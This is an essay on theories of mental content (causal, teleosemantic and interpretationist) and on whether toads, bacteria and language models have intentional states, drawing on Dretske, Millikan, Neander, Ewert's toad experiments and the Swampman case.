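# Do Non-Human Systems Have Intentional States? Theories of Mental Content and the Evidence from Animals and Machines

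## What is an intentional state, and what would count as evidence of one?

An intentional state is an internal state that is about something. The belief that today is sunny is an intentional state because it is about the day's weather. Desires, memories, fears and perceptions are about things too. Philosophers call this aboutness *intentionality*. Most things lack it. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality* that an iceberg is not about anything, though a belief can be about icebergs.

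People have long asked whether other animals or machines have intentional states. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made the question about machines pressing, and opinions differ widely. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence of genuine intentionality in AI systems, while *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) finds good reasons to credit many of them with beliefs and desires. Some of this disagreement is about how the systems work, but much of it is about what an intentional state is, and therefore what would count as evidence of one.

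### Brentano's puzzle

The term "intentional state" covers more than intentions. An intention to go for a walk is an intentional state, but so is the belief that today is sunny, which involves no plan to do anything. Medieval philosophers took the word from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and the philosopher Franz Brentano revived the idea in 1874. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, Brentano's text contains three theses. The first is that every mental state points to something other than itself. The second is that what it points to has "intentional inexistence", which commentators have taken to mean that the object exists inside the mind, that it need not exist at all, or both. The third is that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states have it and nothing else does.

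Intentionality is strange because the object of an intentional state may not exist. Nobody can sit on a chair that does not exist, but children believe in Santa Claus, and a person can want a two-ton diamond although there has never been one. An intentional state also depends on how the person thinks of its object. In an example from Dennett and Haugeland, a man hopes that Jones will marry his sister. Jones is the Mad Strangler, but it does not follow that the man hopes the Mad Strangler will marry her.

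Brentano concluded that no physical thing could have intentionality. Anyone who holds that mental states are states of the brain must reject this conclusion and explain how a physical system can have states that are about something. It is an open question whether being human would have to be part of that explanation.

### Content, vehicle and error

A state's *content* is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. Suppose someone believes, on a cold, bright morning, that today is sunny. The content of the belief is that today is sunny, and this content determines when the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that the belief's truth therefore depends on both its content and the weather. If the person had instead believed that today is hot, the belief would have been false.

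Desires also have content, but they relate to the world differently than beliefs do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe compared a customer's shopping list with a list made by a detective who follows the customer and records what goes into the bag. If the bag doesn't match the customer's list, the customer has made a mistake in shopping, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective should correct the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the customer's.

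The physical state that carries a content is its *vehicle*. In a person, the vehicle is presumably a pattern of firing neurons, and in a language model it would be a pattern of numbers inside the network. Instruments measure vehicles, so a scan or a printout of activity shows that a certain pattern occurred, but establishing what the pattern was about takes a further argument.

A theory of mental content has to leave room for *misrepresentation*, in which a state represents the world incorrectly. Smoke carries information about fire but cannot misrepresent it, because there is no smoke without fire, whereas a belief can be false. Suppose that cats usually cause Joan's belief that a cat is present, but one evening a small fox causes it. Joan seems to be wrong. But a crude causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. Since the fox is now among the causes, the belief must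 have meant "a cat or a small fox", and Joan is right. The same reasoning would make every apparent error disappear. Many philosophers think this refutes the crude theory, because they regard the capacity for error as essential to representation.

### Original and derived intentionality

Sentences are about things too. The written sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" is about Napoleon, but only because people who have beliefs about him use it to communicate. Philosophers call such content *derived* intentionality, and contrast it with the *original* intentionality of a state that has its content by itself. An encyclopedia has derived intentionality, and turning it into a program that answers typed questions does not obviously change that.

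Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, tests the contrast on a vending machine that accepts US quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a certain physical state, which we might read as "quarter here now". Some worthless metal slugs put it into the same state, and this counts as an error only because of the purposes of the machine's designers and owners. Dennett then imagines the machine being shipped to Panama. For some years, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, so standard vending machines could not distinguish them. Once a Panamanian owner has chosen the machine for accepting quarter-balboas, the same physical state is correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and an error when a US quarter does, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

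No one in the debate objects to saying this about a vending machine. Dennett says that what a human state means also depends on what the state is for, though its purpose comes from natural selection rather than an owner. By his account, John Searle, Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke all disagree, holding that there is a fact about what a person believes, independent of anyone's interpretation. The example alone does not settle this dispute. It shows that purposes can separate correct states from errors, but not whether those purposes have to belong to a mind.

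A language model's sentence about Paris is about Paris at least in the way an encyclopedia's is, so producing a meaningful sentence does not show that the model has an intentional state of its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Even if a theory of language gives the model's words truth conditions, that theory can remain neutral on whether the model has mental states.

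### Representation, belief and consciousness

Arguments about animals and machines often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a system has representations, that it has beliefs and desires, and that it is conscious.

*Representation* is the least demanding, though researchers use the word in several senses. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts these senses by how much they require. In the loosest sense, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. A stricter sense requires that the information bear on the system's goals or be in a format the system could use, and another requires that the system actually use it. In the loosest sense, a representation cannot be mistaken. Suppose a brain area responds equally to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. The response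 accurately carries the information "face or face-like thing". Responding to the outlet is a mistake only if we assume that the area's job is to find faces. Machine-learning engineers mostly use the loose sense, which serves their purposes, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that problems arise when they draw conclusions from it about what a model represents in the philosophers' sense.

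Beliefs and desires require more than representation. *Can AI systems have free will?* defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state of things to bring about, or as rankings of such states. A state's role matters as much as its content. A neuron in the visual cortex may represent an edge, but nobody supposes that the neuron believes anything. A belief is a fairly stable state of the whole system that combines with other beliefs and with desires to guide what the system does. According to Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models have internal states meeting the main conditions for representation, but left open whether these states are beliefs, partly because a model's answers shift with the wording of the question.

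Some philosophers would explain belief without appealing to representations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes representationalist theories, on which an internal state embodies a belief, from dispositionalist theories, which define belief by its connection to behaviour. On a dispositionalist theory, a system could believe that today is sunny even if no one could identify the part of it that carries that content.

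A system is *conscious*, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. Most philosophers of mind treat consciousness and intentionality as separate problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though a minority hold that intentionality derives from conscious experience. Work on machines is divided in the same way. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that AI systems may have beliefs and desires without consciousness, and also describes the opposing view that consciousness is required. If the majority is right, proof that a bee or a chatbot has beliefs would not show that it feels anything, whereas if the minority is right, doubts about its consciousness are also doubts about its beliefs.

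### Two questions, and Twin Earth

A theory of content should explain both why a state has any content at all and why it has the particular content it has. The thought that blossoms are forming, for example, could instead have been about pigs flying, or about nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the literature has concentrated on the second question, as in the long dispute over whether a toad's prey detector represents flies, food or small dark moving things. That emphasis is natural for human beliefs, since few people doubt that they have some content. But whether the states of an insect or a neural network have any content is often disputed, and a theory that assumes they do will not help settle the question.

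Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, gave the best-known argument that even a complete look inside a system would not answer both questions. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H2O. In 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to tell the two apart, an Earth speaker named Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have been alike in feelings, thoughts and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applied to H2O and his counterpart's applied to XYZ. So what is in a speaker's head does not determine what the speaker's words apply to. Putnam first drew this conclusion for words and later extended it to thoughts, as the New Statesman (2025) recounts. On the extended view, only Oscar thinks about water, and his twin thinks about twin water. The general view that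 content depends partly on things outside the thinker is called *externalism*. Some philosophers add that the twins also share a "narrow" kind of content. But if externalism is true of ordinary content, a perfect map of a brain or a network would still leave out part of what determines the content of its states.

### How a language model works

A language model is an artificial neural network, which is made of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its *weight*, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. The network takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer recalculates these lists using the surrounding tokens, so that the numbers for "it" come to reflect what "it" refers to. The values that a particular text produces inside the network are called *activations*.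 They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Finally, the network gives every possible next token a probability. It produces text by repeatedly adding a likely token and running the process again.

Training sets the weights. First the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a body of text, often trillions of words long, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then *fine-tune* the network by training it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

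Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from this that a language model only predicts tokens, because the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Their warning counters a quick argument against intentional states in language models without giving a reason to think the models have them.

### Where each theory looks for evidence

Theories of content fall roughly into three families, with interpretationism as a fourth option.

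*Historical* theories hold that a state's content depends on how the state came about, whether through causal contact with things, learning or selection. The most developed of them is *teleosemantics*, which holds that content depends on what a state, or the mechanism that makes or uses it, was selected to do. Such theories explain error easily, since a thing can fail to do what it was selected for. They have more trouble with Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person created by accident when lightning strikes, because it has no history to give its states content.

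According to *structural* theories, a state's content depends on how the system is organised now. On one version, a state has its content because of its inferential connections to other states. On another, it has its content because relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Such correspondences are easy to find, so defenders usually add that the system must use the correspondence to succeed at something.

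Under *constitutive* theories, a system needs a certain physical make-up, or life, or consciousness to have intentional states. The most famous argument for them is Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols that he does not understand. A related view, biological naturalism, ties consciousness to living, metabolising bodies. This view bears on content only if content requires consciousness.

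*Interpretationism* attributes beliefs and desires based on the actions of the whole system. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a definition by Goldstein and Harvey Lederman: a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

| View | Evidence it asks for | In an animal | In a language model |
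|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | The system's past | Evolution and learning | Training data, pretraining and fine-tuning |
| Structural | Internal organisation and its use | Patterns of neural activity and their effects | Activations and their effects |
| Constitutive | Make-up, life or consciousness | Body, metabolism, signs of experience | Hardware and architecture |
| Interpretationism | Behaviour | Choices across varied situations | Answers and actions across varied prompts |

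A theory can draw on more than one row. A teleosemanticist, for instance, may say that the relevant correspondence is the one selection has equipped the system to exploit, and would then want evidence from the first two rows.

Much of the experimental work examines a system's internal organisation and how the system uses it. According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories of content largely agree that an internal state represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the information guides what the system does. Baker and colleagues give the example of monkeys judging the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Various parts of the nervous system may carry information about the motion, but the visual area MT stands out because interfering with it changes the monkeys' decisions.

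When a language model continues a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Researchers can train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a feature from the model's activations, to tell singular subjects from plural ones. If the probe works on new sentences, the activations contain that information. In an *intervention*, researchers can then delete only that information and see whether the model starts choosing the wrong verb. The probe alone is weak evidence, and weaker still in a large network. Landau and Keren report a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible chance correlations between activations and a target property grows as models get larger.

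An experiment can also test for error directly. When the model wrongly writes a singular verb after a plural subject, researchers can check whether the probe's output at that moment is "singular", shift the activations towards "plural", and see whether the model then writes a plural verb. If it does, a false internal state seems to have caused the mistake. But as Millière and Buckner argue, calling the state false presupposes a standard of correctness, which a theory of content has to supply. Someone who thinks that content requires a living body can accept every measurement in this experiment and still deny that the model misrepresented anything.

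## How could a state's causal history give it content?

Judy and Trudy are identical twins, so a photograph of Judy looks just as much like Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera, not because it resembles her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the example to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, which helped start the modern search for a causal theory of mental content. On such a theory, some thoughts are about dogs because dogs have the right kind of causal connection to them.

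It is hard to specify which kind of causal connection gives a state its content. On the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever causes it. Joan's state would then mean "cat or small fox" instead of "cat", so she would not be mistaken about the fox. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*.

Besides foxes, other unwanted causes could trigger the state that means "dog", such as a dose of LSD, an electrode in the brain, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" A real dog triggers the state by way of an image on the retina, so a theory also has to explain why the state represents the dog and not the image. A causal theorist must therefore separate the causes that fix content from all the others without relying on what the state means, because that is what the theory is meant to explain.

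An invented example makes the attempts easier to compare. Suppose a cell in a toad's brain fires 100 times in a summer, and each time the toad snaps at whatever is in front of it. Flies cause 80 of the firings, other edible insects cause 15, and metal pellets rolled past by a researcher cause 5. All are small, dark and moving, and the toad cannot tell them apart. On the crude theory, the cell represents "fly, other edible insect or pellet", so none of the firings is an error, although most people would probably say that the five caused by pellets are.

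### Dretske: information and functions

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) explained content in terms of information. In the revised definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a state of type R *indicates* a condition C if and only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one, provided that certain background or "channel" conditions hold. For example, the height of a column of mercury indicates the temperature only if air pressure, a background condition, is steady.

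In the invented case, when the cell fires, the probability that a fly is present is 0.80, and the probability that an edible insect is present is 0.95. Only the presence of something small, dark and moving has a probability of one, so that is what the cell indicates. Someone could still argue that the cell indicates an edible insect by treating the absence of researchers with pellets as a channel condition, but they would then have to justify choosing that condition over others.

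The cell cannot indicate anything wrongly, because R indicates C only when C obtains. Dretske first tried to account for error by appealing to learning. While an animal is learning to recognise dogs, a teacher makes sure that only dogs trigger the relevant state. If a fox triggers it after training, that is an error. Fodor objected in 1984 that learning has no clear end point. He also pointed out that a fox would have triggered the state if one had appeared on the last day of training, so the animal might just as well have learned "dog or fox". The teacher's intention would rule this out, but an intention is itself a state with content.

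In 1986 Dretske proposed instead that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. This allows for error, but it requires a definition of "function" that does not depend on anyone's purposes. On Karen Neander's influential 1991 definition, the function of an organism's part is to do whatever earlier parts of the same type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes behind that part. Inclusive fitness is, roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. The heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is what kept ancestors alive.

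Philosophers call these *selected-effect* functions. A damaged pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because the function comes from what earlier pineal glands did. Some versions of the definition count only recent selection, because functions can lapse. Penguins' flippers, for example, descend from forelimbs that natural selection favoured for flight, but they no longer have that function. Many philosophers also allow learning and conditioning to create functions, so training might give a neural network functions. Swampman has no functions on this definition.

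Dretske saw a difficulty with his own proposal. Some ocean bacteria that thrive without oxygen contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the oxygen-poor sediment. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. If the magnetosomes' function is to indicate where the oxygen-free sediment is, they seem to misrepresent its location in this case. But we can equally well say that their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly. The same choice arises with the toad. Five of the cell's firings are errors if its function is to indicate food, but none are if its function is to indicate small, dark, moving things, or a certain pattern of light on the retina.

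Philosophers now call part of this difficulty the *problem of distal content*. The problem is to explain why a state represents a thing in the world rather than the nearer link in the causal chain that carries information about that thing. Dretske answered that a state has determinate content only if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, because then there is no fixed list of nearer stimuli that the state could represent instead. But this answer implies that innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent anything, which is hard to believe. By 1988 he seems to have dropped the requirement for content in general, but he still held that the kind of content that explains behaviour depends on learning.

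### Fodor: causes that depend on other causes

Jerry Fodor tried to separate the causes without using functions at all. His thought was that foxes trigger the "dog" state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped triggering it, so would foxes, but dogs could go on triggering it even if foxes stopped. His *asymmetric dependence* theory turns this into three conditions. A state means X if:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the state.
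2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. This dependence holds at a given moment, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a conditioned dog salivate only because food did earlier, but salivation does not mean "food".

Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* applies the theory to frogs, which also swallow pellets. A frog's tendency to respond to pellets depends on its tendency to respond to flies, but not the other way round, so the frog's state means "fly". In the invented example, that would make 20 firings errors, including the 15 at other insects. But if all flies turned white, the toad would stop snapping at them and keep snapping at pellets, which suggests that the basic law concerns small, dark, moving things. On that reading, there are no errors.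 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about dogs. If dogs looked different, the law connecting them to the state would break, but a retinal image of the old kind would still trigger the state. The theory therefore seems to make such states represent something closer to the retina than flies or dogs are.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that an electrode can trigger a brain state whether or not dogs can, so the second condition may almost never hold. It is also odd that a fox's power to cause a brain state, which is a set of chemical events, should depend on a dog's power to cause it. The obvious explanation is that the state means "dog" and people mistake foxes for dogs. But that explanation assumes the content that the theory was supposed to explain, which seems to be the most serious problem for Fodor's account.

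### Millikan: producers and consumers

In her 1984 theory, Ruth Millikan put more weight on what a representation is used for. On her account, a representation stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. Natural selection or learning has shaped the two to work together. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the way its ancestors did when they succeeded.

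Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn other beavers, which dive for cover. Millikan finds the content of a splash by asking why diving after a splash helped beavers survive on the past occasions when it did. It helped because there was danger at that place and time, so that is what the splash represents. When there is no danger, the splash is false and the beavers waste energy by diving. More complex signals work in the same way. The length and direction of a honeybee's waggle dance vary with the distance and direction of nectar, and a bee that follows the dance finds the nectar only if the dance corresponds to the nectar's location.

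In the toad, the visual system is the producer and the machinery for catching prey is the consumer. That machinery has the function of feeding the toad, and it did so in the past when the cell's firing coincided with food. So the firing has the content "food here now", and it misrepresented each of the five pellets as food. This also solves the problem of distal content, because food fed toads in the past, while light and retinal images never did. The firing only has to have coincided with food often enough to be useful, whereas Dretske's definition of indication would require it to guarantee food.

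A signal may not have to be correct very often to have its content. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines that vervet monkeys give their eagle alarm mostly at clouds and aeroplanes. A needless glance upwards does a monkey little harm, but missing an eagle may kill it, so natural selection could favour an alarm that is very easily triggered. The call would still mean "eagle", because only real eagles make looking up worthwhile. Papineau compares the alarm to sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg even though nearly all of them die without doing so. By this reasoning, if pellets had caused 95 of the toad's 100 firings, the content would still be "food", and those 95 firings would have been errors.

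Critics have argued that Millikan's theory makes content too specific. An infected fly does not nourish a frog, and neither does a fly caught while a crow is waiting to eat the frog. The critics say the theory therefore implies that the frog's state means "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of producing a state with that content only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and crows, and it is not. Her reply gives the system that produces a state a role in fixing the state's content, and it is unclear whether this role was already part of her original theory.

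Paul Pietroski raises a different objection with imaginary creatures called the kimu. A mutation gives some kimu a brain state that red things trigger, and they enjoy being in it. Each morning they climb a hill to see something red. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory the state represents the absence of snorf, although a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it and would walk up to a red flag in a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this result, and Carolyn Price defends it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. It would be a better reason, but the kimu's behaviour with the flag suggests that it is not why they climb.

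### Neander: what triggers the state when all goes well

Neander's own theory gives the kimu a representation of red. She begins with *response functions*, which are functions of doing one thing in response to another, as an animal's body may have the function of producing melatonin when the light fades. A perceptual state R represents C, on her account, if two conditions hold:

1. Natural selection favoured the perceptual system for producing R in response to Cs.
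2. If natural selection also favoured producing R in response to something nearer in the causal chain, such as light reflected from Cs, it did so because that was a means of responding to Cs, and not the reverse.

The second condition is her solution to the problem of distal content. The first condition rules out "food" as the content of the toad's state, because a toad's visual system is not causally sensitive to whether a thing is nutritious, and natural selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no toad ever had. The content is instead "something small, dark and moving", or a similar set of visible features, so none of the 100 firings is an error. On her theory, the state would still misrepresent what was there if something large and looming set off the cell, or if brain damage made the toad snap at its own legs.

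| Theory | Content of the cell's firing | Errors in 100 firings (invented numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Crude causal theory | Fly, other edible insect or pellet | 0 |
| Dretske: what it indicates | Something small, dark and moving | 0, since indication cannot be wrong |
| Dretske: what it has the function of indicating | Food, or something small, dark and moving | 5 or 0 |
| Fodor | Fly, or something small, dark and moving | 20 or 0 |
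| Millikan | Food | 5 |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | 0 |

### What makes a toad snap

Experiments on toads have shown that the trigger is more specific than "anything small, dark and moving", as philosophers usually describe it. Since the early 1960s Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues have moved black shapes around common toads and counted how often the toads turned towards them. As Ewert explains in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, a stripe attracts the toad when it travels lengthwise, like a worm, but not when it travels sideways. The shapes that toads treat as prey match beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, and young toads respond to them without practice in catching prey.

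Ewert's group also recorded from single cells in toads that were free to move. Some cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, fired strongly when the wormlike stripe came into view, and the toad turned towards it shortly after the firing peaked. When the stripe moved sideways, such a cell fired only once or twice and the toad sat still. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains these cells made toads turn or snap even when there was nothing to catch. After the researchers destroyed a region that normally inhibits the cells, the same cell fired strongly at the sideways stripe, and the toad went after it. Toads with this damage treated every moving object as prey and no longer fled from anything.

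These results are good evidence that the firing guides the toad's attempts to catch prey, but they do not show whether the firing means "food". Millikan's and Neander's theories differ on nearly every trial. A black stripe is not food, so on Millikan's theory the healthy toads were wrong each time they turned towards one. On Neander's theory they were right until the operation, and wrong afterwards about the sideways stripes. Ewert calls the cells prey detectors, but he defines prey as whatever toads try to catch, so his label does not support Millikan's theory.

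One odd result bears on the problem of distal content. Toads snap at the front end of a moving black stripe on a white background, which is where a worm's head would be. When the stripe is white and the background black, they snap at the back end and usually miss. According to Ewert, the toads aim both snaps at the place where the scene is getting darker. If the cells represented only a patch of darkening, their representation would be accurate even when the toad misses the white stripe. It seems more natural to say that the toad uses the darkening to locate its prey and is sometimes misled, which is how Neander's second condition would treat the case.

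Learning can change what triggers a toad's prey-catching response. Toads repeatedly fed by hand become much less selective, and may try to catch large objects that they would once have avoided. If researchers then inactivate a part of the forebrain involved in learning, the original preference returns. On a theory that only evolution creates functions, the trained toad makes an error when it responds to a hand, even if the hand brings food. If learning also creates functions, the toad's state may have acquired a new content.

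### Does the toad's state have one content?

In 1990, Fodor used the example of a frog snapping at flies to argue that natural selection leaves content indeterminate. Suppose that flies are the only small, dark, moving things in the frog's habitat, and that all of them fit that description. Snapping at flies would then have been exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the frog's detector as having either function. If the content depends on which description we choose, it depends on us, and a theory based on selection has not explained it in natural terms.

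The problem remains even if some small, dark, moving things are not flies, because natural selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. In Neander's example, an altered haemoglobin in antelopes took up more oxygen, which let them climb higher, reach richer pasture and so stay healthier. All of these effects explain why the trait spread, so they all seem to be part of its function. The frog's detector likewise spread because it responded to certain visible features and because that response fed the frog.

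Neander and Millikan can both reply that their theories select one link in the causal chain. Neander selects the visible features, because the frog's visual system is sensitive to them, and Millikan selects the food, because it made snapping useful. Each reply is clear enough, but their answers differ even though both theorists accept the same facts about the frog.

In a review of Neander's book *A Mark of the Mental*, Martinez doubts that Neander's answer is as definite as it looks, because it depends on which property of the insect causes the response, and claims about causes vary with context. In some contexts it is reasonable to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Martinez elsewhere proposes instead that the state represents the natural kind that explains why the useful properties occur together, so its content is something like "fly". Nicholas Agar prefers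 "small, dark, moving frog food".

Other philosophers, including Dennett, accept the indeterminacy. Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that it resembles ordinary vagueness and need not spread to human beliefs. The indeterminacy would also explain why philosophers have failed to agree about the frog. Allen judges a theory of content by whether the sciences that use it succeed. In his example, chickens call at birds of prey only when other chickens are there to benefit. Researchers take the call to mean "avian predator present", not "avian predator and another chicken present", so they already distinguish a signal's content from the full set of conditions that produce it. But no comparable scientific debate depends on the exact content of a frog's neural signals, so Allen considers the frog a poor test case.

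Bergman's position on the toad in the invented example seems the most reasonable. The toad has no other way to check whether something is food, and nothing it does would be better explained by "food" than by "small, dark, moving thing" in every context. The drawback is that there is then no single correct number of errors among the 100 firings. But a firing at something large and looming would be wrong on either reading, so the state does not mean just anything.

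### From detectors to beliefs

Neander offers her theory only for perceptual states. Beliefs and desires need a different or a longer account, because they can be about the future, and future events don't cause present thoughts. Papineau's earlier work supplies an account that begins with desires. On this account, a desire's content is the effect that evolution or learning gave it the function of producing. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose someone wants food and goes to the fridge because of a certain belief. The belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that is what would make the trip succeed.

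Novel desires are a problem for this account, since nobody's ancestors benefited from wanting to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could reply that the concepts in such a desire get their content from simpler beliefs and desires, and that people can then combine those concepts in new ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this reply would need to be worked out in detail before it was convincing. Another problem is that beliefs rarely guarantee success on their own. Reaching the fridge, for example, also depends on other beliefs and on conditions, such as gravity, that the person may have no beliefs about.

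Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget make a more general complaint in their review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*. Neander introduces intentionality through familiar experiences, such as tasting coffee or remembering a beach, but then concentrates on unconscious states that cognitive scientists posit. Her theory may be right about those states and still not explain the experiences. Colour experience might be an example. Some philosophers think it represents objects as having simple colour properties that they lack. If so, healthy visual systems misrepresent colour all the time. Neander's theory does not allow for that, because it says that a perceptual state represents whatever triggers it when the system is working properly.

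### Do bacteria and plants have representations?

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) argues that theories of this kind attribute representations to far too many systems. If having the right sort of function is enough, many bacteria and plants have representations, and Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing does. Burge thinks we should attribute representations to a system only where doing so helps to give a distinctively psychological explanation of what it does. On his view, once a biologist has described the bacterium's magnet, the magnetic field and why the arrangement helped its ancestors, adding that the bacterium represents oxygen-free mud explains nothing more.

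Marc Artiga accepts that very simple organisms have representations. He replies that Burge's argument assumes what it needs to prove, because the two sides disagree about whether attributing representations to these organisms explains anything. A teleosemanticist can say that "the magnet misled the bacterium" does explain something, since it connects the bacterium's death with the reason its ancestors survived.

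Nicholas Shea is also liberal, but he sets a minimum. In his 2018 theory, a system with representations must produce some outcome robustly (in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions). Normally, selection, learning or a contribution to the system's survival must also have stabilised that outcome, and the system must produce it using internal components that correspond to the environment in ways it can exploit. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not qualify, but one that also closes them when the light changes just qualifies. Michael Rescorla and others think that this minimum is still too low, and it is hard to see why a second trigger should give the plant representations.

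Peter Schulte's stricter view borrows from Burge, who holds that perceptual representation begins with *constancy mechanisms*. These track a feature of the world while the stimulation it causes varies. When a person walks away, their image on the retina shrinks, but they do not appear to shrink. Schulte argued in 2015 that teleosemantics can require whatever produces sensory representations to have such mechanisms. Toads would probably meet this requirement, because Ewert reports that in freely moving toads the cells of the tectum respond to an object's actual size, while cells in the retina respond to how much of the visual field it fills. A bacterium dragged along by a magnet does not seem to have anything comparable.

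Patrick Butlin proposed another restriction in 2020, on how an organism uses the state. He argues that a sensory representation does not need a constancy mechanism if it has an *active consumer*, in which one process generates the behaviour and a separate process adapts that behaviour to the surroundings.

Burge's objection does not refute every version of teleosemantics, because a teleosemanticist can add a requirement that excludes bacteria, as Schulte and Butlin each propose. It does challenge defenders of more liberal versions to show what their attributions of content explain. Even they need not say that a bacterium believes anything, since a belief has to combine with other beliefs and with desires.

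## If history fixes content, can we find out what a system represents?

On a historical theory, what a toad's brain cell represents depends on the past of the toad and its ancestors. But researchers who record from the cell examine the toad as it is now. The Swampman case shows that, on such a theory, two creatures could be physically identical and still differ in what they represent, because their histories differ.

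In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, Davidson (1987) imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica walks out of the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends, returns their greetings in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference.

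Davidson still thought that he and Swampman differed. Swampman can't recognise a friend, because he has never met one. When he makes the sound "house", he doesn't mean what Davidson meant, because he never learned the word. Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by his words and has no thoughts, though he added in a footnote that Swampman only needs time to acquire the right causal history. Most teleosemanticists also deny that Swampman has thoughts, but their reason is that natural selection never favoured any part of him for doing anything.

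A neuroscientist who scanned Davidson just before the lightning and Swampman just after it would get the same measurements, because the two are physically identical. Yet on a historical theory, Davidson's brain contains thoughts about houses and Swampman's contains no thoughts at all. So on such a theory, no examination of a system's present state, however complete, can by itself prove what the system represents, or that it represents anything. Likewise, if lightning produced an exact duplicate of one of Ewert's toads, its cells would fire at wormlike stripes just as the original's did, but on Millikan's theory only the original's firings would mean "food".

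### Is Swampman a counterexample?

Many people find it obvious that Swampman would have beliefs, so they think the case refutes historical theories. Papineau (2001), in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, describes two cases that make this intuition harder to dismiss. One came from a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, who asked him whether it would be all right to kill swamp people for meat. Papineau first thought it would be wrong because they might be conscious. But most people who eat beef accept that cows are conscious. They think killing people is worse because people make plans and form relationships, but Swampman can't plan if none of his states is about the future.

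The other case comes from the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson. Patients who can no longer form certain beliefs receive silicon implants that restore the ability. One night an exact duplicate of an implant forms by chance in the laboratory. Surgeons use it by mistake, and it works perfectly. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that the implant had the wrong history.

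Consciousness adds to the difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Many philosophers think that a person's physical state at a given moment determines what they are experiencing. If so, Swampman has experiences. If he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that is an intentional state. Dretske denied that physical duplicates must have the same experiences, and Neander and Papineau deny that experiences must involve intentional states.

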